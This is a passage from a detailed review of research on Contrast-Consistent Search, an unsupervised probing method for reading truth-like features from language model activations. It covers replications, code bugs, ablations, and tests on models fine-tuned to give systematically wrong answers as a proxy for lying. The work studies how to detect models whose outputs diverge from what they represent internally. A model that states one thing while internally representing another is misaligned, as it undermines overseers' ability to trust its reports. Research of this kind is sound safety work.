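This equals 75% when *s* = 1, that is, when half of the variation in the differences comes from which answer is correct. If only 1% of it did, random probes would average about 53%. So on these easy datasets, the contrast pairs and the normalisation had probably made correctness very prominent before any training. This fits Emmons's later argument that the pairs matter more than the loss.

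Roger concluded that CCS beats random probes, though "not by a huge margin". Burns thought the margin was large even where random probes did best, since going from 75% to 95% accuracy cuts the errors to a fifth. They were describing the same gap. In Burns's example, a random probe is 25 points better than guessing, and the trained probe is 45 points better.

Burns also doubted that random probes would do this well on most models and datasets, and recalled an earlier check in which he had found them scoring close to chance. Roger had chosen easy datasets, which gives that doubt some weight. But Burns accepted Roger's practical recommendation to compare new methods with a random probe instead of with 50%. Nine months later, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* used the random-probe baseline as the floor in its experiments and credited Roger for it.

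### The loss on new questions

A probe can be accurate without satisfying the consistency conditions in CCS. Burns and colleagues had not reported the loss on test questions. The first figure in their paper shows the distribution of a probe's outputs, and Roger thought it might lead readers to expect a low test loss. Burns told him that the figure showed training data. Roger then reproduced it with UnifiedQA on the same dataset, COPA, a set of questions about everyday causes and effects. On the test questions, the distribution had a bump around 0.5, where the output favors neither answer.

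To tell whether a given loss was high or low, Roger compared it with the best that a probe could do if it ignored its input. Such a probe gives the same output *p* to both texts of every pair. The confidence loss is then *p*², and the consistency loss is (2*p* − 1)², because the two outputs add up to 2*p* instead of 1. The total is

L(*p*) = *p*² + (2*p* − 1)² = 5*p*² − 4*p* + 1

Its slope, 10*p* − 4, is zero at *p* = 0.4, where the loss is 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20. (Roger's footnote gives the second term as (2*p*² − 1)², which must be a misprint, because with that formula the loss at 0.4 would be about 0.62.)

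The best constant is below 0.5 because the confidence loss rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* found no reason to want this bias, and its experiments use a symmetrical version of the loss, under which 0.4 and 0.6 do equally well.

On test questions, the trained probes' loss was sometimes higher than 0.20. They often rated both texts of a pair as true, or both as false, with great confidence. Suppose a probe gives 0.99 to the "yes" text and 0.90 to the "no" text. The consistency loss is (0.99 + 0.90 − 1)² ≈ 0.79 and the confidence loss is 0.90² = 0.81, so the total is about 1.60, eight times the constant guess's loss. Yet the averaged answer is (0.99 + 0.10)/2 = 0.545, which counts as "yes", so the probe gets full credit if "yes" is correct. One such pair in eight would raise the average loss to 0.20 even if all the other pairs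 had a loss of zero.

Roger diagnosed severe overfitting. In the original set-up, each dataset had at most 600 training questions (in several phrasings), while a probe on UnifiedQA has 1,024 weights. The code already used weight decay, which discourages large weights, and removing it made the test loss much worse and lowered accuracy somewhat. He advised people who wanted a feature that behaved like truth to use more data or stronger regularisation, and Burns called this a useful finding.

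Burns also admitted that the paper should have said the figure showed training data. He had already corrected the final version for the conference and promised to correct the preprint. But he did not think the distinction between training and test data was essential for CCS. He saw CCS as a clustering method for sorting a given set of statements into true and false. If researchers wanted answers to questions beyond human ability, they could include those questions in the training data, since CCS needs no labels. One commenter objected that papers on unsupervised learning usually have a test set, and that the difference Roger had found might show why they need one.

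Burns's argument works for accuracy. The probe's weights don't depend on the correct answers, so a high score on the training questions is a real success. The argument works less well for the loss, which training minimises directly. With so many weights and so few questions, a probe can probably reach a low training loss by dividing the questions in several very different ways, and researchers at Google DeepMind later proved that the loss permits any division. A low training loss is therefore weak evidence that a probe has found something truth-like.

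### Extra words after the answer

In their main experiments, Burns and colleagues put the candidate answer at the end of the text, so the activations they read came from the answer itself. If CCS detects whether a statement is true, adding a few words after the answer should make little difference. Roger tested this by adding various endings. On UnifiedQA they had no effect on accuracy, either at the last layer of the encoder or eight layers earlier. On GPT-J an added full stop was harmless, but "That's right!" and "Mark for this question:" made CCS much less accurate at the last layer.

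CCS performed better with the distracting endings when it was applied eight layers before the end of GPT-J, which has 28 layers. Without those endings, it did about as well there as at the last layer. Roger suggested that GPT-J builds up abstract information in its middle layers and then discards whatever isn't needed to predict the next token. After a statement, the next token often depends on whether the statement was true, but after "Mark for this question:" the model has to predict a mark. UnifiedQA's encoder passes its activations to a decoder instead of predicting tokens itself, so such information can still be useful at the encoder's last layer.

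This explanation, which Roger labelled speculative, doesn't account for one of his results. The endings did not reduce the accuracy of a supervised probe at GPT-J's last layer, and Roger wrote that he did not know why. The layer still contained information about the correct answer that a linear probe could use, but CCS failed to find it. CCS is trained without labels, so it depends on correctness standing out from everything else that varies between questions, and the added words may have made something else stand out more.

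Burns found these results helpful and thought they resembled his own finding that misleading prefixes affect middle layers less than later ones. Roger had advised people who wanted clean results to use UnifiedQA and avoid GPT models. Burns mostly agreed, but suggested also studying T5 or the basic version of DeBERTa, since UnifiedQA's extra training in answering questions might affect the results.

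### Twenty directions at right angles

Burns's plan for identifying a model's beliefs assumed that the model has only a few truth-like features. Roger tested this assumption with recursive CCS, an idea he credited to Nora Belrose. He first trained a CCS probe as usual, then trained more probes one at a time, making each new direction orthogonal (at right angles) to all the earlier ones so that no probe could reuse them.

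Roger ran 20 rounds. For UnifiedQA, with probes trained on all the datasets together, excluding the first direction lowered accuracy from 92% to 91%. Average accuracy fell only slightly over the remaining rounds, so at least 20 orthogonal directions classified the statements about equally well.

Without the added constraint, CCS tended to find roughly the same direction every time. Roger trained it ten times on a single dataset from different starting points and compared the resulting directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for orthogonal ones. Where accuracy was high, the similarities were large for spaces with so many dimensions. Roger considered even 0.4 quite big. Two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.03 in magnitude in UnifiedQA's 1,024 dimensions, and about 0.016 in GPT-J's 4,096. But a similarity of 0.4 still means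 an angle of 66 degrees, so the runs can be similar by this standard even if there are many other good directions.

Training with labels can also yield many good directions. *Null It Out* (2020), a paper on removing information such as gender from a model's representations, had already found that removing one classifier's direction is not enough, because one can often train another on what remains. Its method, iterative nullspace projection, therefore repeats the removal many times. Roger noted that removing the direction found by an ordinary supervised probe leaves about as much information behind as removing one found by CCS.

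Roger took the result as evidence against Burns's hope that a few bits would be enough to pick out the model's beliefs. Choosing one direction out of 20 takes only 4.3 bits. But in earlier experiments, which he did not include in the post, adding several good directions together had often given another good one. If each of the 20 can be in or out of the sum, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million, and choosing among them takes 20 bits, twice the ten that Burns had considered manageable.

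Burns liked the experiment but disputed this conclusion. He replied that he and his colleagues had never claimed to find a uniquely good direction. He cared about how many functionally different features there were, meaning features that give different answers. If true and false statements form two well-separated clusters in a space with many dimensions, boundaries at many different angles will classify them the same way. He thought this was the most likely explanation of Roger's result.

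### One signal in every coordinate

Another commenter, Alex Mennen, offered a toy example that helps to settle part of this, in which every coordinate of the activations carries the same signal plus a tiny amount of noise. Roger replied with an even simpler version, in which all true statements are at the point (1, 1, …, 1) and all false ones at (−1, −1, …, −1). A probe that reads any single coordinate is then always right. With 20 coordinates there are 20 such probes, and they all give the same answer to every question even though their directions are orthogonal.

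In this example Burns is right that 20 orthogonal probes can amount to one feature. Roger's summary described orthogonal probes as "using completely different information", which doesn't follow, since each coordinate here is a copy of the others. Roger's count of bits has the same problem. Adding up any subset of the 20 coordinates gives another perfect probe, so it takes 20 bits to specify which coordinates are in the sum, even though all these probes give the same answers.

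Roger is right that CCS doesn't find all the truth-related information in the activations. In the toy example, a probe that reads one coordinate achieves as low a loss as one that averages them all, so nothing in the training favours the average. Mennen thought it was wrong to call this a failure, because CCS isn't designed to collect all the information. That is a fair defence of the algorithm, but the limitation still matters for ablation experiments, which remove a feature from a model to see whether its behaviour changes. If removing the CCS direction changed nothing, the model might be using another truth-related direction. Burns agreed that CCS is unsuitable for this purpose, and suspected that supervised probes are too.

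### Removing the difference of means

One direction did remove everything that Roger's probes could use. He averaged the activations of the true statements and of the false ones, took the difference between the two averages, and removed that direction from every activation. If *u* is the direction, scaled to length 1, each activation *x* becomes

*x*′ = *x* − (*x* · *u*)*u*

Afterwards, both CCS and supervised probes scored about 50%. In the toy example, *u* points along (1, 1, …, 1), and removing it moves every statement to zero.

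Roger took the idea from *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022), which used it to remove gender from word embeddings. For two classes, a single projection achieved what took 10 to 15 projections with iterative nullspace projection. Some of the information remained, because a non-linear classifier could still identify gender with 81.6% accuracy.

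Roger and Burns drew different conclusions from the ablation. Roger argued that redundancy in the data could not explain the many good directions, since removing a single direction destroyed all the linear information. Mennen objected that removing one direction also destroys all the linear information in the toy data, which are as redundant as data can be. Roger conceded that he had used an ungenerous definition of redundancy. Burns took the result as a sign that there was, functionally, just one truth-like feature.

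The ablation can't support Burns's conclusion either, as another commenter implied. The commenter suggested that the result might be a fact about linear algebra and not about language models, and made a synthetic dataset in which two separate dimensions each helped to predict the label. Removing the difference of means left no useful linear classifier, despite the two sources of information. Three months after Roger's post, *LEACE* (2023), a paper on erasing concepts from representations, gave a general proof for any convex loss, including the one normally used to train a supervised probe. For such a loss, the average loss within a class is at least as high as the loss at the class's average prediction, which for a linear predictor depends only on the class's average activation. Once the two classes have the same average activation, no linear predictor can achieve a lower loss than a constant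 guess.

The guarantee is about loss, so accuracy can still be above chance. Suppose that 90% of true statements have the value 1 and 10% have the value −9, with the signs reversed for false statements. Both averages are zero, but checking the sign still classifies 90% of the statements correctly. Roger mentioned outliers of this kind in reply to the comment, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a related point about scores that measure ranking. The theorem also doesn't cover CCS, whose loss is not convex, so CCS's drop to chance was a little less predictable than the supervised probe's.

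A second toy example shows why the ablation can't be used to count features. One feature represents what is true, and the other represents what people would say. Each has the value 1 or −1 and matches the correct label for 90% of statements, and their errors are independent. They therefore disagree on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of statements. The class averages are (0.8, 0.8) and (−0.8, −0.8), so the ablation removes the sum of the two features and leaves only their difference. That difference has the same distribution for true and false statements, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

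| | One signal in every coordinate | Two features with independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the first probe | 100% | 90% |
| Accuracy after removing its direction | 100% | 90% |
| Accuracy after removing the difference of means | 50% | 50% |
| Statements on which two orthogonal probes disagree | 0% | 18% |

Roger's two experiments correspond to the second and third rows, where both cases follow the same pattern. The last row distinguishes the two cases, but he did not report how often his 20 probes agreed. Their accuracy limits how much they could disagree. A probe with 92% accuracy and one with 91% make errors on 8% and 9% of the questions, so they disagree on at least 1% and at most 17%. That range includes both almost identical probes and probes that make entirely different errors.

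One commenter suggested combining the 20 probes to see whether accuracy improved. The combination should be much more accurate than any single probe if their errors were independent, but no better if they all made the same errors. Roger expected little improvement, because training could already have found a weighted sum of the directions if one worked better. The commenter replied that averaging often helps on test data anyway. Roger invited the commenter to run the experiment, but no result appears in the discussion.

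Burns proposed a different follow-up, in which researchers would sort the statements with CCS, average the activations in each group, and use the difference between the averages as a new direction. This would require no labels. If CCS were right 92% of the time and its errors were random, 8% of each group would belong to the wrong class. The difference between the averages would then be 0.92 − 0.08 = 0.84 times the true difference and would point the same way. In practice, the errors depend on which side of the probe's boundary a statement falls, so the new direction would lean towards the one CCS had already found.

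## Open-source code and small replications, 2023

Roger could re-run CCS because Burns and colleagues had published their code, and several other groups, mostly students or volunteers, soon used it too. Some reproduced the original effect on a few datasets, others changed the method, and a few found failures that the original datasets could not have revealed.

### The released code

Burns and colleagues released their code as a GitHub repository and as a zip file containing the scripts behind their experiments. Roger warned that both had major bugs, which are listed in the unsigned *Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS*. In the GitHub version, the probe lacked its sigmoid, so its outputs could lie outside the range from 0 to 1. A raw score of 3, which the sigmoid would have turned into a probability of 0.95, was used as if it were a probability. If the other text scored 0, the consistency loss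 was (3 + 0 − 1)² = 4, compared with about 0.2 if the sigmoid had been applied.

The zip file matters more for the published results. Most of its faults were nuisances, such as a misspelt default setting and a documented command that did not run, but one could have affected accuracy. For GPT-J, the scripts added a space and an end-of-text marker after each answer. CCS reads the activations at the last token, so it would have read them at the marker rather than the answer. Roger found that adding certain words made CCS much less accurate on GPT-J, though adding a full stop did not. If the published score of 61.7% came from these settings, it may be too low, but confirming that would require a re-run.

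The scripts also rescaled the activations differently from the paper's description, and computed the averages for normalisation before separating training questions from test questions. According to the list, rescaling matters a lot with even slight regularisation. A probe can make up for small activations with large weights, but weight decay discourages this. The GitHub version left rescaling out by default.

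None of this overturned the basic result. Roger's repaired version, a fairly small modification of the zip file, still reached 92% accuracy on the UnifiedQA datasets he selected.

### EleutherAI's library

EleutherAI wrote its own implementation with a very different structure. The original repository's README recommends EleutherAI's library as an improved codebase, according to SourcePulse's summary page, *discovering_latent_knowledge by collin-burns*. EleutherAI's users could run a method on many combinations of models and datasets with a single command. The default method was based on PCA, and users had to ask for CCS.

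*CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025) describes two changes to CCS. The library used a different optimiser, L-BFGS, which made training faster. It also used Platt scaling to choose the sign, fitting a multiplier and an offset to the probe's scores with labelled examples. A negative multiplier reverses all the answers. This method openly uses labels, but if they come from the training questions, it has the advantage that a probe can score below chance on the test questions, which the original scoring rule made impossible.

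The group's own method, VINC, builds on Belrose's derivation for PCA on contrast differences. It weights the confidence and consistency parts of the variance separately and adds a third criterion, that paraphrases of a statement should receive similar scores. VINC finds the best direction by solving an eigenvalue problem, so unlike CCS, it needs no random starting point or repeated training. A later version, VINC-S, could also use labels.

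EleutherAI's researchers also worked on CCS's poor performance on autoregressive models such as GPT-J, which predict each token from the preceding ones. Bashkansky and colleagues report that they too improved CCS on these models when they replicated it, and they credit Belrose and Alex Mallen, another EleutherAI researcher, with earlier work on the problem.

The library's development slowed soon afterwards. The last release under the original name on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, is dated 20 July 2023. A paper on the library, with Roger among its seventeen authors, was submitted to a journal that December and published in October 2025. By then EleutherAI had called the empirical side of its attempt to improve on CCS "largely unsuccessful".

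### Reproducing the effect

Two student projects from a Stanford course on natural language processing come closest to plain replications. In spring 2023, Byun and Baker ran a modified version of the original code on RoBERTa for *Filtering Out Unreliable Language Model Outputs Using Contrast-Consistent Search*. CCS scored 87.5% on film reviews and 88.9% on Amazon reviews, while the model's own answers scored 83.5% and 79.4%.

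These gains contrast with the original results, in which CCS did slightly worse than zero-shot on RoBERTa. The original results covered ten datasets, while Byun and Baker evaluated two, both about sentiment. Byun and Baker also used a weaker baseline, taking whichever answer the model rated higher, without calibration. Their results support the claim that CCS can beat a model's raw answers on some tasks, but they are little evidence for or against the 71.2% average.

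Byun and Baker mainly wanted to use CCS to decide which answers to trust. Their best filters accepted an answer only if the probe's outputs for the two texts were far enough apart. On film reviews, this could keep 29% of the answers, with 99% of those correct, while a similar filter based on the model's own outputs could keep only 7.6%. On Amazon reviews, the figures were 39% and 10%. They did not compare CCS with a random or supervised probe, and they acknowledged that it might simply be a substitute for fine-tuning.

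The other project, *Calibrated Contrast-Consistent Search* by Tao, McCann and Calero Forero, did include those baselines. It tested DeBERTa on film reviews and found accuracies of 86.1% for CCS, 76.8% for a random probe and 93.0% for a supervised probe. Burns had doubted that random probes would do as well on most models as they had in Roger's experiments. DeBERTa was another model on which they did, although film reviews are again an easy dataset.

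Tao and colleagues removed the confidence loss while trying to make the probe's probabilities more reliable, and accuracy did not fall. The probe was 87.4% accurate when trained with only the consistency loss and dropout, which randomly switches off some inputs. Its outputs did cluster around 0.5, the useless solution that the confidence loss is meant to prevent. But training from random weights may not bring them to exactly 0.5, and even a tiny difference between the two outputs is enough to decide the answer.

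### Changing the method

Bashkansky and colleagues presented a way to use conjunctions to settle the sign choice without labels at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2023. They also added early-exit baselines to the original experiments. An early exit applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer's activations, which gives the answer the model would have produced if it had stopped at that layer. CCS can read any layer, while ordinary zero-shot prompting reads only the last one, so part of CCS's advantage might come from the choice of layer rather than the method used to read it.

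Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, asked what the CCS loss was really looking for. Take any direction in the activations, and let *u* and *v* be the scores of the "yes" and "no" texts along it. Their midpoint-displacement loss is

L = (λ − 1) × average of (*u* − *v*)² + λ × average of (*u* + *v*)²

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. The first term rewards directions that push the two texts of a pair apart. The second penalises directions along which both texts move together, because the sigmoid flattens out at both ends and two large scores of the same sign produce almost equal outputs. At λ = 0 only the first term remains, and the method is PCA on the contrast differences. At λ = ½ the loss is twice the covariance of the two scores.

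Fry and colleagues compared several losses on five datasets. The table gives the average accuracies, with λ tuned for accuracy in the midpoint-displacement column.

| Activations from | Random probe | CCS | PCA | Midpoint-displacement | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedQA encoder | 63.6% | 68.6% | 73.8% | 74.1% | 88.4% |
| UnifiedQA decoder | 62.9% | 83.1% | 75.3% | 81.8% | 91.4% |
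| DeBERTa | 72.9% | 77.4% | 86.1% | 87.4% | 91.4% |
| GPT-Neo | 56.0% | 55.1% | 57.4% | 59.0% | 75.8% |
| Mean | 63.9% | 71.1% | 73.1% | 75.6% | 86.7% |

CCS's mean was almost exactly the original 71.2%, but this doesn't replicate that result because the models and datasets differ. The results for UnifiedQA's encoder were much lower than the original 82.1%. On GPT-Neo, an autoregressive model, CCS did no better than a random probe.

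The new loss had the highest average among the methods that train without labels, but Fry and colleagues used labels to choose λ, so its lead over CCS comes partly from supervision. They called the improvement tentative. PCA, which has no λ to tune, also beat CCS on average, although CCS did much better on UnifiedQA's decoder. Fry and colleagues concluded that the exact loss was "not essential for performance" and attributed the performance to the contrast pairs, as Emmons had in May.

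When they tuned λ to imitate CCS instead, the resulting directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.63 with those of CCS, compared with only 0.78 between separate runs of CCS. PCA's similarity with CCS was 0.17, so the two methods can reach comparable accuracy with quite different directions.

Fry and colleagues also advised against reading the probe's outputs as probabilities. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, CCS looked much more confident on UnifiedQA's encoder than on its decoder, but its accuracy was 52.3% on the encoder and 97.8% on the decoder. The gap between a probe's two outputs may still help to rank that probe's answers, as Byun and Baker found, but it can't show which of two probes is more accurate.

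Another team in the same training programme, AI Safety Hub Labs, tried stronger versions of the misleading prefix. Asking UnifiedQA for the incorrect answer before each question cut its zero-shot accuracy from 85% to 27%, while CCS accuracy fell only from 81% to 80%. This separated CCS from the model's own answers much more clearly than the original experiment had, though a model that gives a wrong answer on request is following an instruction, not necessarily deceiving anyone. The result was also largely confined to UnifiedQA. On DeBERTa, mentioning the incorrect answer first brought every method, including supervised probes, below 31%.

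### Balanced labels

Angsten and Hays also began by trying to replicate the original paper. They noticed that all its training sets had equal numbers of questions with the correct answer "yes" and the correct answer "no", a balance that normalisation depends on. This is easy to miss because every contrast pair already contains one true and one false text.

Along a direction that tracks truth, the "yes" text's score minus the "no" text's score includes the constant effect of the final word, which normalisation is meant to remove. It also includes a truth signal, which is positive when "yes" is correct and negative when "no" is correct. Normalisation removes the average of this signal too, and that average is zero only if the positive and negative cases cancel out.

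Suppose that half of the questions are clear, with a signal of 3 or −3, and half are borderline, with a signal of 1 or −1. In a balanced set, the average is zero. If 90% of the correct answers are "no", it is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (−2) = −1.6. Subtracting −1.6 adds 1.6 to every signal:

| Question | Balanced set | 90% "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Clear "no" | −3 | −1.4 |
| Borderline "no" | −1 | +0.6 |
| Borderline "yes" | +1 | +2.6 |
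| Clear "yes" | +3 | +4.6 |

The borderline "no" questions now fall on the "yes" side of zero. They make up 45% of the set, so accuracy drops from 100% to 55%, even though the probe has the right direction. In this example, the probe makes no errors until more than 75% of the answers are the same. With other distributions of the signal, that threshold could be lower or higher.

Imbalance also makes the direction harder to find. The variance of the truth signal falls from 5 in the balanced set to 2.44 when 90% of the answers are "no" and to 1 when all are "no", so PCA is more likely to pick an unrelated feature. CCS has a similar problem, because fewer pairs have scores on opposite sides of zero.

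Angsten and Hays tested this on some of the original models and datasets by dropping questions with one of the two answers. On film reviews, both accuracy and AUROC fell as the imbalance grew. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Adding the same number to every score doesn't change their order, so the misplaced zero in the table would not affect AUROC. Its fall suggests that CCS was also learning a worse direction. The effect was smaller on RTE, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, and on some datasets CCS was surprisingly robust.

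The balanced datasets had therefore given CCS information about the labels, though only that "yes" and "no" were equally common. To balance a dataset, researchers need the answers or a good estimate of their proportions. In safety applications, the proportions may be very uneven. For example, the answer to whether a proposed plan would be catastrophic is hopefully "no" nearly always.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, including Roger, returned to the problem with newer models in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026). They trained probes on proposed solutions to school maths problems and varied the share that were correct. Compared with a balanced training set, CCS and PCA did much worse when all the solutions were correct, as expected, but at least as well when all were incorrect. The averaging argument applies equally to both cases,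 so it can't be the whole explanation. In a second task, detecting malicious computer commands, the training set was at least 99% safe. Only a probe trained with labels on an easier task, without using that set, exceeded an AUROC of 0.75.

### Models trained to make mistakes

Burns and colleagues had also acknowledged that they had not tested CCS on models that actively lie, because they knew of no suitable test. They suggested that someone build one. On 2 December 2023, almost exactly a year after the release of CCS, Mallen and Belrose (2023) published a version of such a test in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*.

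Mallen and Belrose fine-tuned language models to judge sums as one of two characters would, depending on which name appears in the prompt. Alice is always right, while Bob adds one to the first digit of the correct answer, so he accepts 3 + 29 = 42 and rejects 3 + 29 = 32. In Bob's contexts the model's output is wrong in a known way, so researchers can check whether a probe's predictions match the truth or the output. Mallen and Belrose made 24 such models from eight autoregressive models, using three sets of prompt formats.

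In the main test, they trained probes on Alice's easy sums, where the shorter number had at most two digits, and tested the probes on Bob's hard sums, where both numbers had at least four. This imitates a situation where people can check only simple cases and the model is reliable only on those. For comparison, the models' own outputs had an AUROC of 0.89 on Alice's hard sums.

| Probe | Trained on Alice's easy sums | Trained on all sums |
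|---|---|---|
| Difference in means (supervised) | 0.81 | not tested |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs (supervised) | 0.75 | not tested |
| CCS | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| PCA on contrast differences | 0.69 | 0.57 |

The best supervised probe used the difference of means, the same kind of direction that Roger had removed in his ablation. CCS and PCA scored somewhat lower and close to each other, which Mallen and Belrose took as support for Emmons and a reason to prefer the simpler method. CCS averaged 0.71, but its score varied widely between prompts. It scored 0.83 and 0.79 with the two fixed formats, but 0.51 with a mixture of thirteen, where the difference-in-means probe still scored 0.74.

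The second column is more damaging to the case for CCS. A method that needs no labels should be able to learn even from questions that nobody can answer. But when Mallen and Belrose gave CCS and PCA all the sums, from both characters and at every difficulty, performance fell almost to chance. They concluded that these methods "do not benefit directly from being unsupervised". An average near 0.5 could mean that the probes found nothing relevant, or that some followed the truth while others followed Bob and scored below 0.5.

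One result did favour the unsupervised methods, CCS and PCA. Supervised probes on later layers often followed the model's output instead of the truth. CCS and PCA almost never did, so if they worked on Alice's sums, they usually worked on Bob's as well. The contrast pairs partly explain this, because logistic regression also followed the output less often when it used them.

The test has limits that may have put CCS at a disadvantage. Contrast pairs end with an answer, but the models had been fine-tuned to produce answers, not to process text that already contained them. The first version also covered only addition, and its models' errors were triggered by an explicit cue, which a deceptive model would be unlikely to provide.

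EleutherAI later evaluated VINC-S on an expanded set of twelve tasks. Averaged over all layers, the best settings reached an AUROC of 0.648 on Bob's hard questions, compared with 0.63 for difference in means and 0.611 for the PCA method. Those settings gave no weight to negation consistency, the property Burns and colleagues had built CCS on, and adding it lowered this average.

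## Levinstein and Herrmann's generalisation tests, June 2023

Most 2023 re-runs of CCS stayed close to the original paper's datasets and question formats. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) instead tried it on plain factual statements and their negations. They posted their preprint, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, on 30 June, almost seven months after the release of CCS. In it, they asked whether language models have beliefs and, if so, how anyone could measure them.

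Levinstein and Herrmann tested CCS and a supervised probe on LLaMA 30B, a 60-layer autoregressive model from Meta. Azaria and Mitchell had introduced the probe in April 2023, in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*.

### The supervised probe and the word "not"

Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 short statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts, roughly half of them true. For most topics they took a true entry from a table, such as the atomic number of hydrogen, and made a false statement by swapping in the value from another row. They trained their probe, a small neural network with three hidden layers, on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so that it couldn't succeed by learning what true statements about one topic look like. With the best layer of OPT-6.7B, another model from Meta, the probe's accuracy averaged 71%.

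Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt this probe for LLaMA 30B and added 10,000 statements about capital cities. They used the last, fourth-from-last and eighth-from-last layers. On topics left out of training, accuracy ranged from 69% to 97%. The highest scores were on the capitals, which overlap heavily with the cities topic. They kept the best of ten probes for each test, which inflates the scores a little.

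Then they negated some of the statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". A probe that tracks truth should be about as accurate on these as on the originals.

| Layer | Facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after extra training | Companies | Negated companies | Negated companies, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (last) | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% | 72.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% |
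| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% | 76.6% | 46.0% | 62.9% |
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% | 74.2% | 43.1% | 59.6% |

Five of the six scores without extra training are below chance. A probe that ignored the word "not" would get a negated statement wrong whenever it got the original right, so it would score about 18% on the negated facts. The actual scores lie between that and the 82% expected of a probe that handled "not" correctly, so the word had some effect on the probe's output, but too little.

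Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, later suggested a possible mechanism, which is that a model may represent how closely two things are associated, as Beijing and China are. This association matches truth in "Beijing is in China" but gives the wrong answer in "Beijing is not in China". In one LLaMA-2 model, they found that the direction separating true from false plain statements and the corresponding direction for negated statements were opposed in early layers, at right angles a few layers later, and finally aligned.

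For the extra training, Levinstein and Herrmann added the plain versions of the test statements and the negated statements from the other topic. They found the results surprisingly poor and concluded that the probes had probably not found a representation of truth. But when they tested on facts, only 550 of more than 16,000 training statements (about 3%) were negated, so a probe could ignore negation and still do well in training. They accepted that more negated examples would probably produce better probes, and Marks and Tegmark found better generalisation when half of the training statements were negated.

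### Low loss at chance accuracy

CCS should have had an advantage here, since it trains on statements and their negations. Levinstein and Herrmann paired each negated statement with its unnegated version and trained CCS on the pairs. These are simpler than the original contrast pairs, which end in different answers. The two statements in each new pair usually end in the same word and differ in the middle.

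Levinstein and Herrmann tried many settings, and accuracy was always between 50% and 57%. The table shows their results for a probe with one hidden layer of 100 units.

| Layer | CCS loss | Accuracy | Average output, plain statements | Average output, negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (last) | 0.009 | 55.2% | 0.968 | 0.035 |
| 56 | 0.003 | 56.8% | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| 52 | 0.013 | 50.2% | 0.389 | 0.601 |

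The losses are tiny compared with 0.20, the lowest loss possible for a probe that ignores its input. As the last two columns show, the probes at layers 60 and 56 achieved these losses by giving nearly every plain statement a value close to 1 and nearly every negated one a value close to 0. Such outputs satisfy both parts of the loss almost perfectly, but only about half of the plain statements are true, so the accuracy is about 50%. The few points above 50% may come from a slight imbalance between true and false statements.

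Normalisation was supposed to prevent this, but Huben had predicted in December 2022 that a small neural network might still recover the answer word after normalisation. Something very similar happened here with negation. As in Huben's case, a linear probe cannot separate the two groups completely.

Yet linear probes did no better. In *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, a forum version of the paper, Levinstein and Herrmann reported that these probes had accuracies between 53% and 56%, with losses between 0.002 and 0.004. The probes must have divided the pairs in some other way that had little to do with truth. That is easy to do on training data, where Roger had already seen overfitting, because the probes had 6,656 weights for at most 1,162 pairs. The paper doesn't specify whether the reported losses come from training pairs or held-out pairs. If they come from training pairs, overfitting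 explains them. If they come from held-out pairs, the probes had found a real feature that respects negation but is unrelated to truth, which would be worse for CCS.

A low loss is not a sign that CCS has worked. Roger had found accurate probes whose loss on test questions was higher than that of a constant guess, and Levinstein and Herrmann found probes with near-perfect loss but near-chance accuracy. Training ten probes and keeping the one with the lowest loss is therefore not a reliable way to find the one that tracks truth.

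### What most people believe

Levinstein and Herrmann expected that a better normalisation could fix the particular failure they had found. Their more basic objection was that the training objective does not identify truth.

Levinstein and Herrmann begin with supervised probes, which learn to predict labels. People can only label statements that are clearly true or false, which excludes "France is hexagonal" and most claims about the minimum wage. Among the rest, truth coincides with many other properties, such as being commonly believed, being easy to verify online or being accepted by the scientific community. A probe that detected one of these properties instead of truth would still score well.

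CCS needs no labels, so it avoids this restriction on the data. It relies instead on the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. But every proposition obeys that rule. Let *x* be a statement and P(*x*) the claim that it has some further property, such as being commonly believed. Then

Pr(*x* and P(*x*)) + Pr(not *x*, or not P(*x*)) = 1

Pr(*x* or P(*x*)) + Pr(not *x*, and not P(*x*)) = 1

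The property "true and commonly believed" is as coherent as "true". Requiring a probe to satisfy all the axioms of probability would exclude some properties but would still leave many besides truth. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that coherence alone can't distinguish a representation of truth from representations of other concepts.

The conclusion is right, but these equations don't quite establish it for CCS. CCS applies one probe to two texts, *x* and its negation. If the probe detects "true and commonly believed", its output on the second text depends on whether the negation is true and commonly believed. The second term of the first equation is different. The table shows the values for a true statement and then for its negation.

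| Most people… | True | Believed by most people | True and believed | True or believed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| believe the statement | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| believe its negation | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| have no opinion | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

The CCS loss is 0 for a pair with one 1 and one 0, in either order. It is 1 for two zeros and 2 for two ones. The compound properties therefore increase the loss on questions that most people get wrong. A probe could avoid this increase by treating plain and negated texts differently, but normalisation is meant to stop it from telling them apart.

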